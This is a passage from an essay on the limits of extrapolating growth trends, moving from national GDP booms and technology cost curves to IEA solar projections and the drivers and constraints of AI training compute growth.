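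The eight-year minimum excludes shorter booms from the list, and a median of nine years means that many episodes ended about as early as the method could record. The method also ignores small changes, which affects the size of the drop. A country whose growth fades by two points over a decade may show no break.

Pritchett and Summers were most interested in China and India. The median drop would have cut growth from 8.6% to 4.0% in China and from 6.3% to 1.6% in India, but neither country slowed that much. China's GDP per head grew 6.3% a year in the 2010s. That slowdown of a little over two points is too small to count as a break after a speed-up. India still grew at nearly 5% a year from 2013 to 2023, even with the pandemic.

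### What makes a drop more likely

A popular explanation of such slowdowns is the middle-income trap, the idea that countries tend to stall once they are no longer poor but not yet rich. Pritchett and Summers tested it by estimating the chance that a country was near a downward break, given its income and recent growth. They found that fast growth raised the risk far more than middle income did. A country growing at an average rate had a 4.5% chance at China's 2011 income and a 5.7% chance at about $20,000 a head, the most dangerous income level. A country with China's income and growth rate had a 14.4% chance.

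These figures overstate the yearly chance of a break because the calculation counts the years near a break as well as the break year itself. If "near" means one year either side, 14.4% corresponds to roughly 5% a year.

Political change may be another trigger. Pritchett identified 22 cases in which a country moved sharply toward democracy after a decade of above-average growth, and growth slowed in all but one of them, South Korea in 1987. Median growth fell from 5.0% to 1.1%. Regression to the mean alone, with a coefficient of 0.3, would have left growth at about 2.9%, so the transitions seem to have come with an extra slowdown. They may not have caused that slowdown, since an economy already in trouble can bring down a government. Pritchett and Summers thought that a shift in power can stop growth abruptly where investors rely on connections to particular officials, but they did not predict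 that China would become democratic.

### Breaks in the other direction

Growth also speeds up suddenly. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched 110 countries for cases that met three conditions:

- GDP per head grew by at least 3.5% a year over eight years.
- That was at least two points faster than before.
- Output ended above its earlier peak, which rules out mere recoveries.

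"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) identifies 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. More than half of the countries had at least one, and 23 had two. In any one year a country had a 2.7% chance of starting an acceleration, or about one in four over a decade. The median acceleration raised annual growth by four percentage points, and by the end of a typical one, output was almost 40% higher than it would have been otherwise.

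Many accelerations didn't last. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for another decade. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 cases and was positive but slower in 16, while incomes fell in the other 16. Brazil's 1967 acceleration is among those that faded.

They also tried to predict when accelerations would begin, using changes in export and import prices, political upheavals and economic reforms. Only 14.5% of accelerations came with or shortly after an economic liberalisation, and only 18% of liberalisations led to an acceleration. Political change came before about half of the accelerations, but fewer than one political change in seven led to an acceleration. For the accelerations that did occur, the statistical model gave an average probability of only 10%, against 6.6% for all cases, even though it was tested on the same data used to fit it.

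Measurement adds to the difficulty because data sources differ. Hausmann and colleagues repeated the search with World Bank data for the 56 accelerations that both sources covered. The start dates matched exactly in 25 cases and to within two years in another 15. Ten of the accelerations did not show up in the World Bank data. For Haiti after 1990, one database has incomes growing 12.7% a year and the other has them shrinking by 5%.

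So the likely direction of a surprise depends on how fast a country is already growing. Forecasters should worry mostly about a drop when an economy is booming, but if they write off a stagnating one, they may miss its next acceleration, as most people did with China before 1978.

### From a single path to a range

Wilson and Purushothaman introduced their results with "If things go right". In one of their tests, slower convergence cut China's projected 2050 GDP by 39%. They tested their assumptions one at a time but gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how likely such a shortfall was. Nearly twenty years later, Goldman Sachs economists still wrote on VoxEU that the risks in projecting so far ahead were substantial and that they did not view their results mainly as a forecast.

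Climate economists had a similar problem, because they need GDP projections for a century or more to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. From 2010 the US government used five scenarios. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports that critics said these did not span the true uncertainty in GDP, population and emissions, and replaces them with probabilistic projections.

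Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, built such projections from data on 113 countries over the 118 years from 1900 to 2017. They first removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, so that recessions would not obscure the long-run movements. They then split each country's income into two parts:

log of GDP per head = common trend + the country's own position

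The common trend follows average income in the rich countries, and its growth rate can change slowly over the decades. A country's own position is how far it is above or below that trend. This position tends to move back toward a shared average, but very slowly. For a typical country, the correlation between its current and future positions takes about 230 years to fall to one half. Müller and colleagues simulated both parts many times to get a distribution of future incomes for each country.

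The forecast ranges are wide. Average growth in American GDP per head over the next 50 years is forecast to have a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.6% and 2.7% a year. Americans would end up 1.35 times as rich as today at the bottom of that range and 3.8 times as rich at the top. For the world as a whole over 100 years, the two-in-three range is 1.1% to 3.0% a year, which means incomes between 3 and 19 times today's.

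The range for a single country's average growth narrows slightly over longer periods because good and bad decades partly cancel. Its typical width falls from 2.7 percentage points over 50 years to 2.2 over 100. The range for the level of income still widens, because the smaller difference in growth has twice as long to compound.

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of expert economists with a statistical method for analysing long-run trends. It reported median growth in world GDP per head of 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below the median would raise income per head to about 2.3 times its 2010 level by 2100, and growth one standard deviation above would raise it to about 16 times. Both methods implied much more uncertainty about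 growth than studies of climate damage had assumed. With this wider range of growth rates, the chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe scenario then in use was more than 35%.

### How good the ranges are

A forecast range is useful only if outcomes fall inside it about as often as intended. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested ranges designed to contain the outcome 68% of the time, at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in GDP per head, the ranges from several fairly simple models contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the median country.

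Müller and colleagues tested their model more strictly by fitting it to data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 and checking where each country later ended up relative to the common trend. If the ranges were accurate, a quarter of the countries should land in each quarter of the forecast distribution. In the forecasts from 1987, 30% landed in the lowest quarter after 20 years and 17% in the highest, which is fairly close. In the forecasts from 1977, 57% landed in the lowest quarter and 11% in the highest.

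The model fitted to 1977 was much too optimistic about most countries at once. Many developing countries, including Brazil, stalled in the 1980s. Shared errors like this don't cancel when a forecaster adds up several countries, so a forecaster setting a range for the BRICs' combined GDP can't safely assume that one country's bad luck will offset another's good luck.

The width of the range also depends on an assumption about how much the common trend's growth rate varies in the very long run. The 118 years of data contain almost no information about this, so Müller and colleagues had to choose a plausible amount. Their choice gives a two-in-three range of 0.9–2.7% for the common trend over 100 years. Assuming half as much variation narrows the range to 1.3–2.6%, and assuming 50% more widens it to 0.5–2.9%.

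Using data from many countries also helped. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own history alone, the ranges were usually much wider and some central forecasts were absurd, such as South Korea's GDP per head reaching more than six times the American level after 100 years.

A forecast's range can also include the outcome when its central path is off. Pritchett and Summers's twenty-year forecast of 3.9% annual growth for China now looks too low, but it had a standard error of 1.6 points, so the range within one standard error ran from 2.3% to 5.5%. To finish above that range, China would have to average more than 5.3% a year from 2023 to 2033, slightly faster than it grew in 2024.

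### A yearly chance of a break

For a country in the middle of a boom, one range around a smooth path is a poor description, because the boom will probably either continue or stop. A forecaster can say this directly by giving a yearly chance of a break alongside the central path. If the chance is p each year, the chance that the boom survives t years is

(1 − p)^t

If a boom has a 5% chance of ending each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. A break is more likely than not within 14 years, although in any given year the boom will most likely continue. This may be why consensus forecasts rarely include a break. Pritchett and Summers knew of no case since 1950 in which the consensus forecast predicted an American recession a year ahead, although recessions came every five or six years.

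Suppose GDP per head grows 7% a year during the boom and 2% after a break. The table shows GDP per head after 20 years, depending on when the break comes.

| Boom lasts | Size after 20 years (start = 1) | Chance that a break has come by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 | 23% |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 40% |
| 15 years | 3.0 | 54% |
| all 20 years | 3.9 | 64% |

Averaged over all the possible break dates, the economy ends up 2.8 times its starting size, the same as with steady growth of 5.3%. But the single most likely outcome is 3.9 times, and there is a one-in-six chance of no more than about 1.7 times. Someone deciding how much to lend the country needs to know about that risk.

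The 28 very fast episodes give a rough estimate of the yearly chance that a boom ends in a drop in growth. They lasted 313 years in total and 19 ended in a drop, or about 6% a year. That rate is too low for an older boom, because the method can't record an end in the first eight years. Eleven episodes lasted more than ten years, and six of these ended in a drop during the 60 years they ran beyond that point, or 10% a year, though six drops are very few to estimate a rate from. A boom has a 29% chance of surviving another twenty years at the 6% rate and a 12% chance at the 10% rate.

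Using a constant yearly chance of a break also assumes that a boom's age doesn't matter, unlike the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. China had been booming for 33 years by 2010. With a 6% chance of a break each year, it had a 42% chance of avoiding one for the next 14 years, so the gradual slowdown that followed was not unlikely.

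## When a constant growth rate predicted well

Most booms end, but a few countries have grown at nearly the same rate for a century, and simple extrapolation has worked well for them. Pritchett and Summers, who mostly argue against extrapolation, give Denmark as the best example in its favour. Danish GDP per head grew 1.90% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate for 94 years from a starting level of $3,891 (1990 dollars at PPP) gives $23,212 for 2010. The actual figure was $23,513, so the forecast was 1.3% too low.

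The paper's text dates the starting level to 1910, but the calculation counts from 1916. If 1910 is right, the same rate gives about $26,000, which is 11% too high. That is still a good forecast for a century ahead, since the error is only 0.1 percentage points a year. For the forecast to come within 1.3%, the growth rate had to be right to about 0.014 percentage points. Twenty-six years of data can't give an estimate that precise, so the near-perfect match was partly luck.

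Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, did the same for the United States. An economist in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per head since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have overshot by only about 5%, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards. Jones credits the idea to a colleague who in turn credited Summers, so both examples trace back to the same economist and were probably chosen because they work.

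Even the American rate was only roughly constant. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts it at 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970. In his 1995 paper he also compared 1900–29 with 1950–87 in fourteen other rich countries. All fourteen grew faster in the later period, by between 0.6 points a year (Canada) and 4.0 (Japan), and the difference was statistically significant in six. Over 37 years, four extra points a year multiply income more than fourfold, so extrapolating Japan's earlier growth rate from 1950 would have greatly underestimated its income in 1987. Denmark grew 0.8 points a year faster in the later period. If that difference was real, its growth over the century looked steady only because slower and faster periods happened to offset each other.

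### Growing near the average

Pritchett and Summers attribute the Danish success to growth near the average, where extrapolation and regression to the mean give nearly the same forecast. Regression to the mean, with an average of 2% and a persistence coefficient of 0.3, gives a growth rate of 1.97% and a forecast for 2010 of about $24,800, which is 5% too high. Ignoring Denmark's record and assuming 2% growth gives about $25,500, which is 8% too high. All three methods did well, so the Danish case doesn't show which is best.

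For a country growing at 6%, extrapolation multiplies income by about 280 over 94 years, while the shrunken rate of 3.2% multiplies it by about 20.

A forecaster in 1916 also could not have known that average growth in the second half of the century would be about 2%. Extrapolating from Denmark's record alone would have given the right answer, but the forecaster could not have told from that record that its growth rate was the one to trust.

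A second objection is that economists identify the leading countries after the fact. Today's leaders show steady growth partly because countries that stopped growing dropped off the list. Pritchett and Summers concede this in a footnote, citing Argentina. In 1890 its GDP per head was about the same as that of Austria, France or Germany, and much higher than that of Italy, Norway, Sweden or Spain. A forecaster choosing a prosperous country to extrapolate in 1890 could easily have chosen Argentina, whose growth later broke four times. The objection is weaker for the United States, which a forecaster in 1929 would have picked without hindsight because it was already the world's leading economy.

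### What kept the American line straight

Steady American growth is puzzling because many things economists expected to speed it up were increasing. The average adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. The number of scientists and engineers doing research grew exponentially. In the growth models Jones was testing, a lasting increase in research permanently raises the growth rate, but American growth did not speed up. Jones concluded that either such changes have no permanent effect on growth or their effects had all cancelled out by "some astonishing coincidence".

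Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer an explanation that needs no coincidence. They write growth as a product:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds that the number of researchers has been rising while their productivity has been falling sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that their number has doubled about every ten years. In the other cases, too, the number of researchers grows by multiples while productivity growth changes only a little (Conversable Economist, 2020). For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant (The Register, *Boffins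 fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017).

A short calculation shows how much depends on that doubling. Suppose ideas get harder to find in proportion to the progress already made, and research effort, which had been growing 5.3% a year, stops growing. The growth rate after t years is then

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + 0.053·t)

Growth that started at 2% a year would fall to 1.3% after ten years and to 1% after nineteen. It would slow because researchers are a share of the population, so research effort can't outgrow the population forever. A chart of GDP doesn't show this limit, so a century of steady growth wouldn't have revealed the coming slowdown.

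Not all economists accept this account. Schumpeterians, who trace growth to firms replacing one another's products, hold that steady growth requires only that a country spend a steady share of its GDP on research. The American share has shown no clear trend, so on their view growth could continue at the old rate for as long as the share holds. Both accounts fit the past, but they imply different outcomes if the number of researchers levels off. In a more recent essay on American growth, Jones writes that projecting 2% has worked very well historically, and gives reasons why future growth could be slower or faster.

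### The falling cost of 53 technologies

One or two countries are too few to show whether steady trends are common. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on the unit costs of 53 technologies. Costs fell by about 1% a year for the slowest to improve, about 10% for solar modules, nearly 40% for transistors and more than half for DNA sequencing.

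Their method was to stand at some year in the past, look only at the previous few years of data, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Using five years of changes each time gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average change + random shock

A line fitted through the data treats a bad year as temporary, so that the cost soon returns to the line. In a random walk, a bad year shifts the whole future path. This makes the forecast simple, because it starts from the latest cost and applies the average past change. It also gives a formula for how wrong the forecast should be. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past changes used and τ the number of years ahead, then

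expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate, and more data cannot remove it. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the average change. This second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it dominates long forecasts, but it shrinks as the record gets longer. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

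| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 16 years of data | 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. They chose the strength of the effect to match the errors, but used a single value for all twenty horizons.

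Forecasts based on longer records also had smaller errors, roughly as expected if each technology improved at a constant underlying rate. The longest record compared in detail, 16 years, gave the best forecasts. National growth rates are much less persistent, with only about 30% of a country's above-average growth carrying over to the next decade.

A forecast of solar module prices from 2013 used 33 years of data, in which the price fell by an average of 10% a year and the annual changes in its logarithm had a standard deviation (K) of 0.15. It projected that the price would keep falling at about that rate. The expected fall by 2030 is 1.7 in logarithms, with a standard error of about 1.0. This leaves a 5% chance, which the trend line alone would not show, that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

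The sample makes technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known which ones to drop. Of the 53 that remain, 39 are chemicals and metals, many with records that stop around 1972. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

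The size of the shocks, K, rises almost in proportion to the speed of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line on which K is 0.02 plus about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a forecast over the same number of years is much less certain for a fast-improving technology than for a slow one.

As with research and American growth, these steady trends may depend on something else that was growing. Wright's law, an old alternative to simple extrapolation, holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than those based on time alone, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. This is expected if production grew exponentially, as Farmer and Lafond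 say it roughly did for most of these technologies. The data therefore can't show whether costs would have kept falling if production had stopped growing.

### Solar forecasts that flattened too early

Farmer and Lafond were much less sure about extrapolating production than costs, because production seems more likely to depart from an exponential. But assuming a slowdown can produce even larger errors, as it did for solar power.

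The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. Critics have long complained that its solar projections are far too low. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reports that the outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, when it added 50. Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, so its count is worth checking against the IEA's own figures.

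The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* reports that solar generation grew 42% a year from 2000 to 2010, when it reached 32 terawatt-hours (TWh). In its central scenario, solar generation rises to 332 TWh in 2020 and 846 TWh in 2035, or by 30 TWh a year in the 2010s and 34 TWh a year after that. The IEA therefore projected nearly linear growth after a decade of exponential growth. The world generated 2,778 TWh of solar power in 2025, according to figures that Argus Media took from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember.

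| Solar generation in 2025 | TWh |
|---|---|
| IEA's central scenario of 2012, interpolated | about 500 |
| Actual | 2,778 |
| 42% a year continued from 2010 | about 6,200 |

The IEA's path was too low by a factor of about 5.5, and the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 2.2. Solar power in 2025 was already more than three times the level in the IEA's scenario for 2035.

The critics were therefore right about the IEA, but growth did slow. Solar generation has risen a little more than tenfold since 2015, or about 26% a year. Farmer and Lafond's rough extrapolation, offered for perspective and not as a forecast, had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. On that path it would have supplied around a tenth by 2025. In 2025 it supplied 8.7% of electricity, which is perhaps 3.5% of all energy, since electricity takes about 40% of primary energy.

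In the IEA's defence, its outlooks are scenarios. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* says they are not predictions or forecasts, and the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* describes its main scenario as giving "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel today" under prevailing policies. If governments later subsidised solar power more generously, the scenario's assumptions no longer held, but its arithmetic may still have been sound.

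That can't explain most of the error. Even in the 2012 outlook's scenario where governments acted strongly enough to limit global warming to 2°C, solar generation reached only 1,371 TWh in 2035, half of the world's actual solar generation in 2025. Private companies that do make forecasts were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209 GW. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, which the industry had already passed when PV Tech compared the figures.

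The IEA also repeated the error after seeing it. The blog post *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* notes that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected the same flat path from there. In 2018, its baseline had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). Its 2025 outlook projects 540 or 650 GW for 2035, depending on the scenario (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). The world installed a record 647 GW in 2025, according to Ember figures reported by TaiyangNews, so even the higher scenario has almost no growth in yearly additions over the decade. A flat path could be right this time, but the IEA projected roughly the same path when yearly additions were less than a tenth as large.

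The agency predicted slower trends much better. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, who favour a fully renewable energy system, compared all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what followed. They wrote in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. Total demand grew 2.6% a year from 1965 to 2013, and at that rate misjudging a slowdown causes only a small error.

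### Birth rates, and how long to let a trend run

An Astral Codex Ten essay lists cases where forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. The first is a 2026 paper that predicted a plateau in AI progress, the second is the solar projections, and the third is the United Nations' birth rate projections. The essay argues that in countries where birth rates are falling, the UN has repeatedly projected that the fall would soon slow, but the rates have kept falling at the same pace.

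This is weaker evidence than the solar case. The essay rests on a chart of countries whose birth rates kept falling, which can't show how often birth rates elsewhere levelled off when projected. South Korea's birth rate may also have finally levelled off, according to the essay. The UN was probably right that birth rates can't fall forever, since they can't go below zero, but wrong about when they would stop falling.

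For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends a default known as Lindy's law, by which a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age a lasts another t years is

a / (a + t)

By 2013 solar energy had been growing at 42.5% a year for 30 years, so the rule gave a 71% chance that this rate would continue until 2025. It did not, but an outcome with a 29% chance is not very unlikely. Whether the trend has ended also depends on the definition, because solar power is still growing fast, though no longer at the old rate.

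Lindy's law also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it ages. The history of national booms doesn't support this, since booms older than ten years were at least as likely to end in any given year as booms in general.

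## What drives the growth of AI training compute

Lindy's law uses only the age of a trend. A forecaster can do better for training compute by splitting its growth into factors, as growth accounting does for countries, and asking how far each factor can grow. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (roughly the five largest at any given time) has grown about 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

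The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT sharply raised demand for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

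### Chips, speed and running time

The compute in a training run is a product:

training compute = number of chips × performance per chip × length of the run

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using large models released since 2018.

| Factor | Growth a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | Chip supply, power and budgets |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | The pace of chip design and manufacturing |
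| Length of the run | 1.53× | About nine months |

The three rates multiply to 3.65, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, because the data on each factor cover different models. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip performance for the rest. A fourth factor, how fully the chips are used, may have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models.

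Forecasters can't calculate a ceiling for performance per chip, because it isn't a share of anything, but some of the gains can happen only once. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as expecting a one-time gain of about sixfold from designing chips specifically for deep learning. About threefold would come from spending less of a chip's cost on moving data, and twofold from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Singapore's move from unschooled workers to secondary-school graduates was also a one-time gain.

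Run length is the factor with the clearest limit. Since 2020 it has grown about 1.4 times a year for frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The reason is that a company commits to its chips and methods when a run starts, and both keep improving while it waits. Suppose a company needs a model by a fixed date and starts training T years before it. A longer run uses the chips for longer, but starts with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful compute is proportional to

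T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central figure.

At the current pace, the largest runs will reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing, compute growth will slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and three years of growth will multiply compute by about 45 instead of 125. Faster progress in methods would lower the limit on run length. If methods improved sixfold a year, the same formula would put the best length below six months. Companies can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for stopping at nine months,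 or use more chips to make up for the lost growth.

### How much of the world's chips one run can take

If the compute used by the largest training run grows fivefold each year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. Starting from 5%, that share would reach 100% after log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 years.

The 5% is an illustration, and the real share is much smaller. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 28,000 H100s running for a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. About 13 million of those were therefore sold in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 0.2% of what they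 could do in a year.

The table gives the years until the share reaches 10% and 100%, with run length still growing and with it fixed.

| Share today | Run grows | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5× a year | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 3.6× a year | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.2% | 5× a year | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.2% | 3.6× a year | 10.7 | 17.0 |

On these numbers, the chip supply would not stop the growth of the largest run before the 2030s. But no company can devote all its chips to one run, because it also needs them for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The limit on a company's total compute therefore matters more, and growth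 would reach it much sooner.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a case where they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

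The large cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is the growth rate of chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, which, with the same improvement in chips, gives compute growth by a factor of about 5.2 a year. Compute for the largest runs grows faster than chip sales because spending on those runs grows faster.

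### Money, power and chip supply in 2026

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of American GDP. If OpenAI and Anthropic used most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass half of American GDP within three years. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI itself begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

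Cash to fund more compute is already tighter than it was. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw down savings or borrow. The AI companies that rent the chips are also spending far more than they did three years ago. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Tripling or quadrupling spending from these levels takes far more money than it did from $433 million, and investors would need to see enough revenue to fund it. So far revenue has grown too, with Anthropic's annualised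 revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Power has grown nearly as fast as compute. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years its computing power rose about 17-fold, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate and the compute used in a training run grows 5-fold a year, the power a run needs will grow about 2.7-fold a year while runs keep getting longer, and 3.8-fold once they stop getting longer. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that all the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. By July they were drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

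Most companies prefer to train on one site, so the size of the largest site is another limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites that could be the largest in early 2028 are mostly under construction, and forecasters can count them. Forecasters of national growth have rarely had such good evidence about the next two years.

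A company can get around the limit by training across several sites, though less efficiently. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains in remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*.

Limited factory capacity can also slow the supply of chips. An AI chip is a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory, and a shortage of packaging capacity or memory limits sales even when there are enough processors. Supply was tight in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, but it still grew. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled.

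### How earlier forecasts of compute turned out

People have been extrapolating training compute since 2018, so several forecasts can now be checked. In May of that year, OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, reproduced in Brain Networks Laboratory's *[OpenAI] AI and compute* (2018), reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes an earlier version that gave 3.5 months.) OpenAI thought it worth preparing for much more capable systems "as long as this trend continues", but didn't forecast that it would.

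OpenAI's line, which doubles every 3.4 months, implies that compute grows about 11.5 times a year. Compute has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, so extending the line for seven years would have overestimated compute in 2025 by a factor of more than 1,000. The line reached the 2025 level in 2022, about three years early.

Part of the fast early growth in training compute came from two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves them out of its trend because they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. It also suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed after training runs reached about 10²² operations because companies could no longer scale up on small clusters of chips and had to build large dedicated ones. The early scaling resembles the start of a national boom, when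 an economy grows fast by using idle resources.

Critics soon saw that the trend would become unaffordable. Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could pay for it. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, projected that on OpenAI's trend one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if the price of compute halved every two years. On the same trend, training a single model would take every GPU in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. Even with ten times as many GPUs as estimated, that date would be only a year later.

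The arithmetic was right, but the trend did not continue. Lohn and Musser had already noticed that GPT-3 and the large models of 2021 fell below it. They also came close on the compute for the next step, estimating that a model a hundred times bigger than GPT-3 would take 7,600 GPUs running for a year and cost about $200 million. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that GPT-4 used about 25,000 GPUs of the same type for 90 to 100 days, or about 6,500 GPU-years.

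They wrongly concluded from this that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Growth of 11.5 times a year had to end, but it could slow without becoming modest, and compute kept growing 4 or 5 times a year. They estimated that a training run about the size of Grok 4's would cost over $2 billion, which they thought a nation-state could afford. Three and a half years later, a private company paid about $490 million for that run.

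If a training run cost $490 million in 2025 and that cost grew 3.5-fold every year, it would match the annual output of the American economy by about 2034. A tenfold error in the starting cost would move that date by less than two years.

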